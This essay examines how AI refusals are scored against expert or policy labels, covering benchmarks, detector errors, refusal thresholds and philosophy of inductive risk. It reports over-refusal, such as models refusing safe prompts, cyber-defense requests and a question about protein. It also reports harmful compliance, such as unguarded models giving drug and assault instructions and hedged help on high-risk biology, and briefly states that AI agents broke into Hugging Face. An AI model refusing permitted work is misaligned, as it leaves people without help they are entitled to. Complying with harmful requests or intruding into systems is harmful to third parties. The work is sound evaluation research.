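# Expert Opinion as Ground Truth for Judging AI Refusals

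## Refusals, reference labels and the two-by-two error table

A refusal is a response in which a generative AI model, or a filter placed around it, declines to do what the user asked. Companies that build models such as ChatGPT and Claude train them to refuse certain requests (help with a violent crime, say) and to answer the rest. The models answer some requests that they should have refused and refuse some that they should have answered. To count these mistakes, researchers run a model on a set of requests and compare each response with a label that records the right decision for that request. These labels often come from experts, and the measured error rate depends on them as much as on the model.

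### Two kinds of mistake

Developers want their models to give few harmful answers. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tested an early open model from the French company Mistral without any safety instructions. The model complied in full with 64% of 200 plainly unsafe prompts, and its answers included drug recipes and instructions for assault. Developers can easily reduce such answers by making a model refuse more often, but a model that refused everything would be useless.

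A needless refusal usually takes a little of the user's time and causes some annoyance. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* gives an example from June 2026, when Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, responded to the question "What is protein?" by handing the user over to a less capable model. The harm can be greater. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, examined 2,390 exchanges in which students at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition asked AI for help while defending live computer systems against professional attackers. Outright refusals made up 12.2% of the outcomes. The rate was 43.8% for requests about hardening a system, 34.3% for malware analysis, and zero for reading logs, a task whose vocabulary rarely sounds like an attack.

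Röttger and colleagues do not regard the two mistakes as equally bad. A needless refusal does not obviously cause harm, they argue, so many applications can reasonably tolerate some of them in return for fewer dangerous answers. Campbell's figures count against applying that everywhere, since a defender who gets no help with a piece of malware stays exposed to it. (A student competition can't show how much damage such refusals do elsewhere.)

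### A term from diagnostic medicine

Doctors faced this counting problem long before AI developers did. To measure how well a new test detects a disease, they need another way to find out which patients have it. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma et al., 2015), a checklist for reporting such studies, sets out the usual terms. The "index test" is the test under evaluation, the "target condition" is the disease it should detect, and the "reference standard" is the best available method of establishing whether a patient has that disease. A "gold standard" would be a reference standard that makes no errors. The phrase entered medical research in 1979, by analogy with the monetary gold standard.

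The terms apply fairly directly to refusals. The model is the index test, the target condition is "the model ought to refuse this request", and the reference standard is whatever supplies the labels, such as an expert panel or a written policy.

Even in medicine, most conditions have no gold standard in the strict sense of a single error-free test, as Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) point out in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*. One common substitute is a group of experts who decide each patient's diagnosis from all the available information. If the group gets diagnoses wrong, the accuracy figures for the test being evaluated can be badly wrong too.

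"Ground truth" is used less consistently. *What is gold standard and what is ground truth?* (Cardoso, Pereira and colleagues, 2014) applies it to reference values that rest on consensus and that nobody has checked, or can check. Machine-learning researchers often use it for whatever labels they have. It is clearer to keep "ground truth" for the correct answer itself, where one exists, and "reference standard" for the source meant to report it.

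*The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* explains that investigators usually cannot determine the target condition with certainty, so a study can only establish how well the index test and the reference standard agree. By the same reasoning, a published error rate for refusals measures disagreement with whoever wrote the labels.

### The four cells

Comparing the model's decisions with the labels gives a four-cell table called the confusion matrix. "Positive" here means a refusal, just as a positive blood test means the test flagged a disease. Suppose a test set has 1,000 requests, 200 labeled should-refuse and 800 labeled should-answer. The model refuses 180 of the 200 and 80 of the 800.

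| | Label: should refuse (200) | Label: should answer (800) |
|---|---|---|
| Model refuses (260) | True positives (TP): 180 | False positives (FP): 80 |
| Model answers (740) | False negatives (FN): 20 | True negatives (TN): 720 |

Four measures come out of this table, along with the false-positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity:

- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of should-refuse requests that the model refuses. Here it is 180/200, or 90%.
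- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of should-answer requests that the model answers. Here it is 720/800, also 90%, so the false-positive rate is 80/800, or 10%.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the model's refusals that the labels support. Here it is 180/260, or 69%.
- Youden's J = sensitivity + specificity − 1. Here it is 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8.

The false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both involve the 80 needless refusals. A critic could report that 31% of this model's refusals were mistaken while its developer reported a false-positive rate of 10%, and both would be correct. Precision also depends on the share of requests that deserve a refusal. If that share were 10 in 1,000, which is probably closer to ordinary traffic than one in five, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would refuse 9 of those 10 requests and 99 of the other 990,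 giving a precision of about 8%.

J summarizes the table in one number. W. J. Youden proposed it in 1950 for diagnostic tests, though C. S. Peirce had published the formula in 1884. A perfect model scores 1. A model that refuses everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so it scores 0. A model that answers everything also scores 0, and one that refuses at random scores 0 on average. J weights sensitivity and specificity equally by convention, not because of any judgement about harm. In the example, each harmful answer lowers J by 1/200 and each needless refusal lowers it by 1/800. One harmful answer therefore counts as much as four needless refusals, only because the test set has four times as many requests that should be answered as requests that should be refused.

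Even so, J reflects how closely a model's refusals track risk, which a refusal rate alone does not. In May 2026, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on the same 141 prompts about protein design. The researchers sorted the prompts into three tiers of biological risk using fixed rules, such as whether an organism appears on a US government list of dangerous agents. The models' strict refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. xAI's Grok 4.20 ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate but had the highest J, 0.787, because its refusals followed the risk tiers more closely than any other model's.

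### The same model under different labels

Suppose that a second panel reviews the 80 needless refusals and decides that the model was right to refuse 40 of them. Those 40 requests move from should-answer to should-refuse. The false-positive rate falls from 10% to 5.3% (40 of 760), and every other measure improves, although the model has not changed.

If the panel had instead reviewed the 720 requests that the model answered and decided that it should have refused 40 of them, the false-positive rate would have barely changed and sensitivity would have dropped to 75%.

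| Measure | Original labels | 40 refused requests become should-refuse | 40 answered requests become should-refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% (180/200) | 91.7% (220/240) | 75% (180/240) |
| False-positive rate | 10% (80/800) | 5.3% (40/760) | 10.5% (80/760) |
| Precision | 69% (180/260) | 85% (220/260) | 69% (180/260) |
| Youden's J | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

Forty labels are 4% of the set, and competent people could plausibly disagree about that many. The disagreements are probably concentrated among the requests the model refused, since the features that trigger a refusal will often worry a cautious expert too. The choice of which labels to review also matters, because a panel that reviews only the alleged false positives can lower the false-positive rate or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it.

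Diagnostic researchers know this effect well. Bossuyt and colleagues note that estimates of sensitivity and specificity can differ because studies define the reference standard differently. In their checklist, they therefore ask authors to describe the standard in enough detail for others to replicate it, and to explain their choice if alternatives exist.

### How over-refusal became measurable

Until 2023, most safety tests looked for models that were not safe enough, so they consisted mainly of unsafe prompts. Such a test set has no should-answer column, so it cannot yield a false-positive rate.

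Röttger and colleagues filled in the missing column by writing 250 prompts by hand, 25 in each of ten types. Each was intended to be clearly safe but to share vocabulary with unsafe prompts. One example asks how to kill a Python process, meaning to stop a running program. They also made small edits, such as replacing the process with a person, to produce 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Meta's Llama 2, with its original safety instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and 99.5% of the unsafe ones. OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and 97.5%. Counting only full refusals, J is about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.62 for Llama 2, compared with 0.23 for the Mistral model without safety instructions.

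Two annotators read each response and agreed between 94% and 98% of the time, depending on the model. They labeled whether, and how fully, the model had refused, not whether it should have. The authors themselves decided whether each prompt was safe when they wrote it. Hardly anyone would dispute that the prompt about the Python process is safe, but the authors concede that other cases are less clear. A developer might sensibly refuse requests for violent material in a fictional setting, they write, because users can otherwise get almost anything by adding that it is for a novel.

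Newer models soon answered nearly all of the 250 safe prompts. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used language models to build a much larger set. One model wrote harmful requests and then rewrote each into five milder ones. Three other models (versions of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini) voted on each rewrite, and the benchmark kept those that a majority voted safe. This produced 80,000 supposedly safe prompts in ten categories. About 1,000 of them, which at least three leading models had refused, became a hard subset, and the researchers added 600 toxic prompts to detect models that answer everything. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones was 0.89, so models that refused more toxic prompts generally refused more safe ones too. Refusal rates also depended heavily on the choice of prompts. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus refused 9% of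 the full set and 91% of the hard subset.

The choice of judges also mattered. Cui and colleagues tried Claude 3 Opus as a judge but dropped it because it labeled many prompts toxic that the other models labeled safe. It agreed with the Llama judge on only 56% of prompts. With a stricter judge on the panel, fewer prompts would probably have counted as safe, and some of Claude's own refusals might not have counted as errors.

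To validate the three-model vote, Cui and colleagues took 100 prompts and collected five labels for each: one from the vote, one from an author of the paper, and three from hired workers. They treated the majority label as the truth. The vote was 93% accurate and the author 94%, but the labels from both counted toward the majority they were scored against. (The paper's table counts "safe" as the positive label, so a false positive is a toxic prompt labelled safe.) The three workers agreed with each other only 43% of the time. The researchers attributed this to the workers' lack of specialist knowledge, which is plausible, though some of the prompts may simply have been hard to classify. Two experts later read all 1,319 prompts in the hard subset, and at least one of them objected to 38, or 2.9%. The researchers reviewed these, considered about nine debatable, and left them in.

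Both teams fixed what counted as safe before they scored any model, one by writing the prompts to be safe and the other by choosing three judges and a voting rule. Most of the resulting labels look sensible. But while an autopsy can show that a doctor's diagnosis was wrong, it is not clear what could show that a "should refuse" label was wrong, or what justifies calling such a label the truth.

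## Deciding what a refusal label asserts

It is hard to say what could prove a refusal label wrong, partly because the label can mean several different things. Depending on who wrote it, it may record what the model did, how dangerous an answer would be, what the provider's rules require or allow, or what the model should have done. Evidence that disproves one of these claims may be irrelevant to the others.

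### Four questions behind one label

Suppose a user pastes part of a malicious program into a chat and asks what it does, and the model declines to say. Someone reading the transcript records a refusal. A malware specialist thinks an explanation would add very little risk, because security companies have already published several. The provider's policy forbids malware analysis for users who have not verified their identity, and this user has not. Another person weighs the small risk against the value of helping people defend their computers, and concludes the model should have answered.

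All four could be right, because the refusal is a true positive if the reference standard is the provider's policy and a false positive if it is the fourth person's judgement.

| Question | What would make the label true | Who could know |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse? | The text of the response, read under a stated definition of refusal | Anyone who reads the response carefully |
| How risky would a full answer be? | How much the answer would add to the chance and scale of harm, compared with what the user could do without it | Specialists in the subject, in part; the provider may know more about who asks |
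| Did the request break the provider's policy? | The policy in force at the time, as the provider interprets it | The provider's policy staff, and outsiders if the provider publishes its rules |
| Should the model have refused, all things considered? | The facts about risk and benefit, plus a defensible way of weighing them | No single profession |

A risk estimate is a claim about the world, but people can rarely check it. One harmful outcome does not show that a low estimate was wrong, because unlikely things sometimes happen, and nobody can observe what the same user would have done without the answer. Outcomes from thousands of similar requests would be better evidence, if anyone could collect them. Whoever makes the estimate also has to specify which answer it covers, because an AI could respond to a question about a dangerous organism with working instructions or with textbook biology,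 and these carry very different risks.

A policy label is easier to settle, at least for the people who wrote the policy. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes refusal policy as something developers set through training. Their method only stops a model's refusals from weakening when developers make its output more random, and it preserves mistaken refusals along with sound ones. Policy labels have a similar limit. They can show that a model follows its provider's rules, but the rules may be bad, and a revised policy can turn earlier correct refusals into errors. They are also a poor basis for comparing providers, since their models have different rules to follow.

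Assigning the all-things-considered label requires the facts about risk and a judgment about how much risk is acceptable for a given benefit. No risk estimate contains that judgment. Critics who complain of over-refusal usually have this label in mind, and it is the hardest of the four to justify.

The reasons models give for refusing do not help much in telling these questions apart. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and sorted the refusals by stated reason, separating policy-based reasons (the model's guidelines do not allow it) from ethics-based ones (the act is harmful or illegal). Most of the models gave ethical reasons. But a model may cite ethics because its training rewarded that wording, so the stated reason is weak evidence about which label a request deserves.

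### What the model could have known

A should-refuse label also depends on how much the person writing it assumes about the user. Suppose a nurse and a would-be poisoner type the same question about how much of a common medicine is dangerous. A label based only on the conversation has to be the same for both, while one based on all the facts can be "answer" for the nurse and "refuse" for the poisoner. Philosophers similarly distinguish what a person ought to do given all the facts from what they ought to do given their evidence.

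The choice of label can determine whether a model looks competent. Suppose 1,000 people send exactly this question and 10 of them mean harm. Under full-facts labels, any model that receives only the question will refuse both groups at the same rate on average. Its expected Youden's J is therefore 0, no better than refusing at random, however good its judgement is. If the label instead rests on the conversation and the judge thinks the question deserves an answer, a model that always answers is right all 1,000 times.

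It is therefore fairer to score a model's decisions against labels based only on the conversation. Labels based on the full facts are more useful for judging the whole service, including the harm and inconvenience caused by not knowing who its users are. A provider would want these labels when deciding whether to verify users' identities. Campbell's figures for the cyber defense competition are closer to this second type, because Campbell knew that the students were defenders, though some of the same requests could have come from an attacker.

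The definition of a refusal label also needs to state what "the conversation" includes. A deployed model may see instructions from the application's operator, earlier messages, uploaded files, and sometimes a note that the user is a verified professional. An expert who reads one sentence in a spreadsheet sees none of this. An expert can also see too much and judge in hindsight. If a user reveals a harmful plan in the fifth message, an expert who has read all five may mark the first answer as a failure, although nothing in the first message was suspicious.

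Test sets often leave these details open. Each XSTest prompt is a single English sentence that usually contains nothing about the person asking. Röttger and colleagues write that models should refuse the unsafe prompts "for most applications", so even those labels depend on an application that the prompt does not specify. A model that screens messages for a police force might have good reason to answer some of the unsafe prompts.

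### Whether the model refused

The surface question comes closest to having an objective answer, because the response itself contains all the evidence. People who read the same response usually agree. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), three of the authors labeled a set of responses to the 450 XSTest prompts. Each pair agreed on 89.7% to 95.3% of the responses. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.79 to 0.91. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) reports 97.9% agreement between two human annotators on a larger set of 2,250 XSTest completions.

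Li and colleagues' two coders did better still, agreeing perfectly on whether 100 responses delivered all, part or none of what the user requested. But both coders were authors, and the team had refined its definitions over three practice rounds. Authors also did the labeling for Röttger, Joad and Howard, so outsiders with less practice would probably agree somewhat less often.

The disagreements look systematic rather than careless. In Joad and colleagues' data, the first and third annotators agreed with each other 95.3% of the time, but each agreed with the second only 89.7% of the time. The second annotator's labels were also the closest to those of WildGuard, a classifier that labels refusals. I think the second annotator and WildGuard both counted a wider range of responses as refusals.

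The responses they disputed fit that explanation. One asked for more detail before recommending a restaurant. Another said that, as an AI, it could not give specific pest control advice, then offered general information about bed bugs. A third objected to the premise of a nonsensical question about black olives. WildGuard labeled all three responses as refusals.

### Automated detectors

Evaluators with thousands of responses to label normally use software. The simplest method searches for stock phrases such as "I cannot". It matched the human label on 90.0% of the 401 responses where all three of Joad's annotators agreed, and WildGuard matched it on 96.3%. Over all 450 responses, however, WildGuard matched the majority label only 89.5% of the time, which implies that it matched on about 17 of the 49 disputed responses. Leaving out disputed responses therefore overstates how accurate a detector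 will be in use.

Howard and colleagues found much the same with a panel of three classifier models. Pairs of human annotators agreed on 82% to 90% of 50 responses, and the panel matched the human majority on 45. On the other five, the panel labeled the response a refusal, but two of the three humans did not. Two of those five responses declined requests about fictional things, such as Sherlock Holmes's medical records.

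Small detector errors can greatly inflate the measured refusal rate when real refusals are rare. The best of seven detectors that Zhang and colleagues compared on the 2,250 completions agreed with the human label 95.1% of the time, with a sensitivity of 95.9% and a specificity of 94.2%. If a model refused 10% of should-answer requests, a detector with those error rates would report 0.10 × 0.959 + 0.90 × 0.058, or about 14.8%. If the model refused only 1%, the detector would report about 6.7%, and roughly six in seven of the refusals it counted would be answers. The true effect is probably smaller, since detectors seldom mistake a plain, direct answer for a refusal. Newer models refuse few safe prompts, so a person should read the flagged responses before anyone publishes a false-positive rate.

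*How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) shows that an automated judge can label real answers as refusals. The researchers asked 26 models survey questions about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa, and used a small language model to judge which responses were refusals. Three people then read 500 of the responses it had labeled refusals. By majority vote, they found that 136 (27.2%) contained a real answer. Agreement between the readers, measured by kappa, was 0.976.

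The researchers also wrote a rule-based screen to find such cases. It flagged 138 of the 500 sampled responses (27.6%) as probably mislabeled, and the readers confirmed 123 of these. Across all 218,901 alleged refusals, it flagged 79,818 (36.5%), but that figure is rough. The nine-point gap is too large to be chance in a random sample of 500, so the sample may not have been typical of the whole. The readers also saw only responses that the judge had called refusals, so they could not find refusals that the judge had missed.

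The errors were concentrated in a few models. Zahraei and colleagues measured how much more often each model declined sensitive questions than harmless ones. Correcting the errors reduced the average gap only from 7.3 to 6.2 percentage points, but reduced the gap for FANAR-1.9B, a small Arabic-focused model that tends to ramble, from 20.5 to 1.9. A detector that is acceptable on average can still badly misrank individual models. Survey questions that call for a number are unusual, and the judge was small, so the 36.5% should not be applied to other benchmarks.

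### Partial answers, hedges and redirects

In many of the mislabeled survey responses, a model gave a reason not to answer and then answered. It would say that it had no data, then estimate a 3, or it would decline to give personal opinions, then give the requested number as a hypothetical. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that refusal is a matter of degree, which a yes-or-no label hides.

Researchers use rules to settle these cases, but their rules conflict. Röttger and colleagues count any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, even if the answer is inaccurate. They count a response that only suggests alternatives as a full refusal, and one that mixes refusing with answering as a partial refusal. Howard and colleagues ask whether the model declined the central request, openly or implicitly. Li and colleagues look only at what the model delivered and ignore what it claimed to be doing.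 In their own experiments, Zhang and colleagues count a response as a refusal if the model states anywhere in it that it is unable, unwilling or not allowed to carry out the request, even if the answer follows.

| Response | Röttger and colleagues | Howard and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a refusal, then answers in full | Partial refusal | Not a refusal | Full compliance | Refusal |
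| Offers only a safe alternative, without stating a refusal | Full refusal | Refusal | Non-compliance | Not a refusal |
| Delivers part of what the user asked, without stating a refusal | Full compliance | Not a refusal | Partial compliance | Not a refusal |

These rules are all reasonable because they serve different purposes. Zhang and colleagues study how single words trigger refusal language, so they need a label that records whether that language appears. Someone measuring whether users get help, or whether dangerous information gets out, should label responses by what the model delivered. But two error rates are comparable only if they use the same rule.

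Counting partial refusals as refusals can by itself change a result substantially. Llama 2 with its original safety instructions fully refused 38% of XSTest's safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%, so its false-positive rate is 38% if only full refusals count and 59.6% if partial ones do too. Without those instructions, the rates are 14% and 29.6%. The choice hardly matters for GPT-4, whose rates are 6.4% and 8.4%. Many of Llama 2's partial refusals were responses to figures of speech. When asked about killing time at an airport, it first declined to promote harmful activities and then suggested pleasant ways to wait. The user gets the help along with a pointless lecture, so it seems harsh to count this as equal to no answer.

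Partial answers are more worrying when a request deserves a refusal, because a response can open with a warning and still reveal the dangerous part. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 leading models hedged but still helped on the study's highest-risk biology prompts. A yes-or-no label cannot capture this pattern. The safest practice is to keep partial responses as a separate category and report error rates with them counted as refusals and again as compliance.

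The term "compliance" can also mislead. In XSTest it means answering the user, but in *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of high-risk biology prompts, it means refusing as required. Claude Sonnet 4.6's compliance rate of 96.4% on *BioTIER* is the best of 52 models, whereas the same rate on XSTest's unsafe prompts would be alarming because the model would have answered nearly all of them.

### Refusals for lack of evidence

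Models also decline questions because they lack the information to answer them, and the labels for these refusals have a much firmer basis. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, a paper from October 2025, test models that answer questions from documents supplied with the question. (At least two unrelated benchmarks are called RefusalBench. The other is Weidener's set of protein-design prompts.)

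The researchers took questions that leading models could answer and introduced a flaw into the question or the document. For example, the document might state two different revenues for the same company, or give two people's salaries when the question asks for a city's average income. They used 176 kinds of alteration at three strengths. At the lowest strength, the flaw is minor and the model should still answer, while at the other two it should refuse. The strength of the alteration therefore determines whether a case is labeled should-answer or should-refuse, and nobody has to weigh harms against benefits to label it.

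This makes its false-positive rates easier to interpret. On the single-document version, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the necessary refusals but wrongly refused more than 60% of the answerable questions. A reader who doubts one of those errors can check the document for the answer.

Even built-in labels contain mistakes. The researchers kept an altered question only if several language models all approved it. A human expert then reviewed 180 items from each of the benchmark's two versions and passed 93.1% of one and 88.3% of the other, which has several documents per question. With more documents, it is presumably harder to be sure that no answer remains.

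Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, report complete agreement on a similar task. Two reviewers judged that all 128 refusal examples in the paper's benchmark required a refusal and that none had a defensible answer. The researchers had selected the 128 from a curated set of 200, so this result is weak evidence of how often reviewers would agree on unselected examples. For the benchmark's answerable questions, the second reviewer saw the first reviewer's verdicts before deciding. If the refusal examples were reviewed the same way, complete agreement would have been easier to reach.

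Separate evidence suggests that most of the 128 labels are right. A panel of language models, which did not know which questions were supposed to be unanswerable, judged whether each document supported an answer. It judged that 3.6% of the documents in the refusal examples did, compared with 39.3% of those in the answerable ones. The 3.6% is 23 documents, which a skeptic could read in an afternoon to check whether any labels should change. Two experts who disagree about the malware request can't check their answers against a document in this way.

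## What experts can settle and what depends on values

Two experts who label the same request differently may disagree about how likely harm is, or only about how much risk an answer is worth. Evidence can narrow the first kind of disagreement but may have no effect on the second.

### The refusal threshold

Take the question about how much of a common medicine is dangerous, and suppose again that ten of every 1,000 people who ask it mean harm. Let p be the chance that the person asking will misuse an answer, here 1%. Let H be the harm that misuse would do and B the benefit of a legitimate use, measured on the same scale. Answering brings an expected harm of pH and an expected benefit of (1 − p)B, so refusing is right when

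pH > (1 − p)B, which is the same as p > B / (B + H).

The refusal threshold, B / (B + H), depends only on the ratio of H to B. If misuse would be 9 times as bad as a legitimate use is good, the model should refuse when the risk of misuse is above 10%. If misuse would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

Two experts can disagree about whether a model should answer without either making a factual mistake. Suppose both accept that p is 1%. The lenient one weighs H at 50 times B, which gives a threshold of 1/51, or 1.96%. The risk is below that, so she says the model should answer. The strict one weighs H at 1,000 times B, which gives a threshold of 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so he says the model should refuse. In units of B, both expect a benefit of 0.99 from an answer, but she expects a harm of 0.5 and he expects a harm of 10.

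Better evidence about p would end this disagreement only if it changed the estimate of p substantially. At 5% both experts would refuse, and at 0.05% both would answer. Between 0.1% and 1.96%, the label depends on whose weights the evaluator adopts, so a request in that range is a contested item however well everyone understands the facts. Experts can still settle the labels of many requests without agreeing on values, when the risk is clearly above or below every threshold a reasonable person might hold.

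The formula makes some important simplifications. H and B each combine facts, such as how many people an overdose would injure, with value judgments, such as how an injury compares with a nurse's convenience. The example assumes that the experts disagree only about the value judgments. The formula also assumes that a refusal prevents all the harm and all the benefit, although many people will find the information elsewhere. If half the would-be poisoners and half the nurses would find it anyway, H and B both halve and the threshold stays the same. Public availability weakens the case for refusing only if it helps malicious users more than legitimate ones. The formula also assumes that expected value is the right thing to compare. Someone who thinks it is wrong to risk helping a poisoner at any odds will reject the formula whatever the medical facts are.

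### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about a closely related problem, which Carl Hempel later named "inductive risk", meaning the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) gave the argument its best-known form. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists must decide when it is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would want far more confidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because he judges it ethically worse to poison people than to sell them faulty buckles.

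Hempel's version is even closer to the refusal problem. As Douglas recounts it in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), a rule for accepting hypotheses has four possible outcomes: accepting a true one, rejecting a false one, accepting a false one and rejecting a true one. Nobody can say whether the rule is good until they have assigned a value to each outcome. The four cells of a refusal table need values in the same way, and the threshold B / (B + H) follows from one choice of those values.

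The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes Richard Jeffrey's 1956 objection that scientists needn't accept or reject a hypothesis, because they can assess how probable it is and leave the decision to others. An expert on poisons would report that p is 1%, and somebody else would choose the threshold. Rudner had already replied that reporting a probability of 1% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 1%, and that hypothesis could also be wrong.

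That reply seems too quick. An expert who is unsure can give a range, such as 0.5% to 3%, and *Inductive Risk* lists several critics who propose this kind of answer. A range commits the expert to much less than a verdict does, but this one contains the lenient expert's threshold, so someone still has to decide. Philosophers still disagree about how widely the argument applies. Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, describes it as widely accepted but defends Jeffrey's response, and Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, doubts that it applies to an idealized scientist who reasons perfectly with probabilities.

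Experts can disagree even when they examine the same evidence, as an example from Douglas shows. In a study published in 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and looked for liver tumors. Pathologists evaluated the same slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumors each time. In 1990, seven pathologists used a new classification system that was meant to be clearer. They still disagreed, so they voted and counted four out of seven as a consensus.

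Some slides were borderline. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth benign makes dioxin look safer and may expose the public to too much of it, while one who calls them all malignant may impose needless costs on industry. Douglas concludes that pathologists ought to consider which mistake would be worse. Hiding the doses from them would have helped only partly, because the higher doses caused liver damage visible on the slides.

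If a form offers only "low" and "high" risk, a cautious expert will tend to round a borderline request up, and the evaluator will then record a value judgment as a risk estimate. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that advisers can't avoid such judgments because of the form in which they have to report their results. With a finer scale, experts round by less, but they still have to round.

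Douglas gives values an indirect role in judging claims. Experts may use them to decide how much error to tolerate, but she agrees with Hempel that wanting a claim to be true is not evidence for it. She also notes that the consequences of a mistake hardly matter when there is almost no chance of making one. A specialist who is certain that an answer contains only textbook material can therefore label it low-risk, whatever their views on caution.

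### How to recognize an expert

An evaluator who isn't a toxicologist has to decide which toxicologists to believe. Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He considers five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, whether other experts agree, credentials and other experts' appraisals, signs of bias, and past track records.

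Novices have trouble judging experts' arguments directly, although if one expert answers every objection and the other can't, that may be some evidence in the first expert's favor. Experts' interests are easier to check. Goldman cites a comparison of published cancer drug studies in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An evaluator should therefore say whether a model's developer paid the experts who judged its refusals.

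Agreement among experts adds evidence only if their judgments are at least partly independent. Suppose an expert calls a request high-risk 80% of the time when it is, and 20% of the time when it isn't. That verdict multiplies the odds that the request is high-risk by 0.8/0.2, or 4. If a second expert who is equally accurate and fully independent agrees, the odds are multiplied by 4 again, for a total of 16. But if he is just as likely to agree with her when she is wrong as when she is right, his agreement doesn't change the odds. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, disputes the general principle that Goldman draws from such cases, and says Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. Dependence is still a practical concern for panels whose members trained together, and probably for votes among language models that learned from much of the same text, such as the three that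 labeled the prompts in OR-Bench.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. He argues that novices can use them because some claims they can't judge at first are easy to check later. Only a specialist can predict an eclipse more than a century ahead, but on the day anyone in the right town can look up and see whether it happens. If an expert is repeatedly right about such things, even people who have no idea how she does it can see that she knows something.

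Experiments can test parts of a risk estimate. If a specialist says that an answer would save an attacker most of the work, researchers can give the answer to test subjects under controlled conditions and measure how much work it saves them. There is no comparable way to check the claim that harm deserves 1,000 times the weight of benefit.

### Moral expertise

Some people may be better than others at weighing harms against benefits, and if so, evaluators should ask them. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think philosophical training and experience help people acquire it, though they disagree about what it consists of. The survey is only weak evidence that such expertise exists, since the philosophers were in effect assessing the worth of their own training, and it doesn't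 show evaluators how to identify the experts.

Most people would also find it odd to adopt a moral view purely on someone else's word, though they routinely accept medical and engineering opinions that way. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues that moral deference seems suspicious because deferring to someone no better placed than oneself is suspicious on any subject. If that is right, a toxicologist's view of how to weigh the risk of an overdose against a nurse's convenience should be considered, but given no more weight than the view of anyone else who has learned the same facts.

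### Disagreement without a mistake

Philosophers call a disagreement "faultless" when two people hold opposing views and neither is mistaken. Their usual examples concern taste, such as whether a dish is delicious. Whether moral disagreements can be faultless is much more controversial. Someone who believes in objective moral truths will say that at least one of the two experts has the wrong ratio of H to B, even if nobody can tell which.

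Evaluators can leave this unresolved as long as they know whether anything available to them would show that one label is an error. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a similar question about disputes over science and policy, namely whether there are claims that one side accepts and the other rejects, although both share the evidence and have good reasons. "The model should refuse this request" seems to be such a claim when p is 1% and the experts' thresholds are 0.1% and 1.96%. The strict expert may be wrong in some ultimate sense, but scoring a model as mistaken for refusing, as he would, still needs a justification beyond the facts.

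The label is safer if it records the weights along with the verdict. The lenient expert can also accept "Refuse, if misuse is 1,000 times as bad as legitimate use is good," because she would give the same label if she started from that ratio.

### What experts can add to a debate about values

Experts should help estimate H and B as well as p, because they know about consequences that others miss. According to the abstract of a talk at the AAP 2026 Conference, a philosophy meeting in Australia, climate scientists help decide which policies and outcomes are worth considering, and policymakers even need them to put numbers on how good or bad the outcomes are. In security, someone who has never had to respond to an attack could easily set B too low. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging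 Face found that leading models refused to help with critical parts of the defense, so it switched to open-weight models, which it could run itself.

Part of the gap between 50 and 1,000 may therefore be factual. The strict expert may know that overdoses of this medicine are often fatal, or the lenient one may know that a good antidote exists. Asking both experts to list the consequences they have in mind before weighting them would reveal such differences.

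People can also argue about the weights themselves. An expert whose threshold is 0.1% must, to be consistent, refuse every request with a risk of 0.5% and the same ratio of harm to benefit. If he would answer some of these, he has to explain the difference or lower his ratio. A ratio of a million to one would mean refusing whenever the risk exceeds about one in a million, which would rule out much ordinary medical and chemical information. Arguments like this can eliminate extreme positions but are less likely to bring everyone to a single number.

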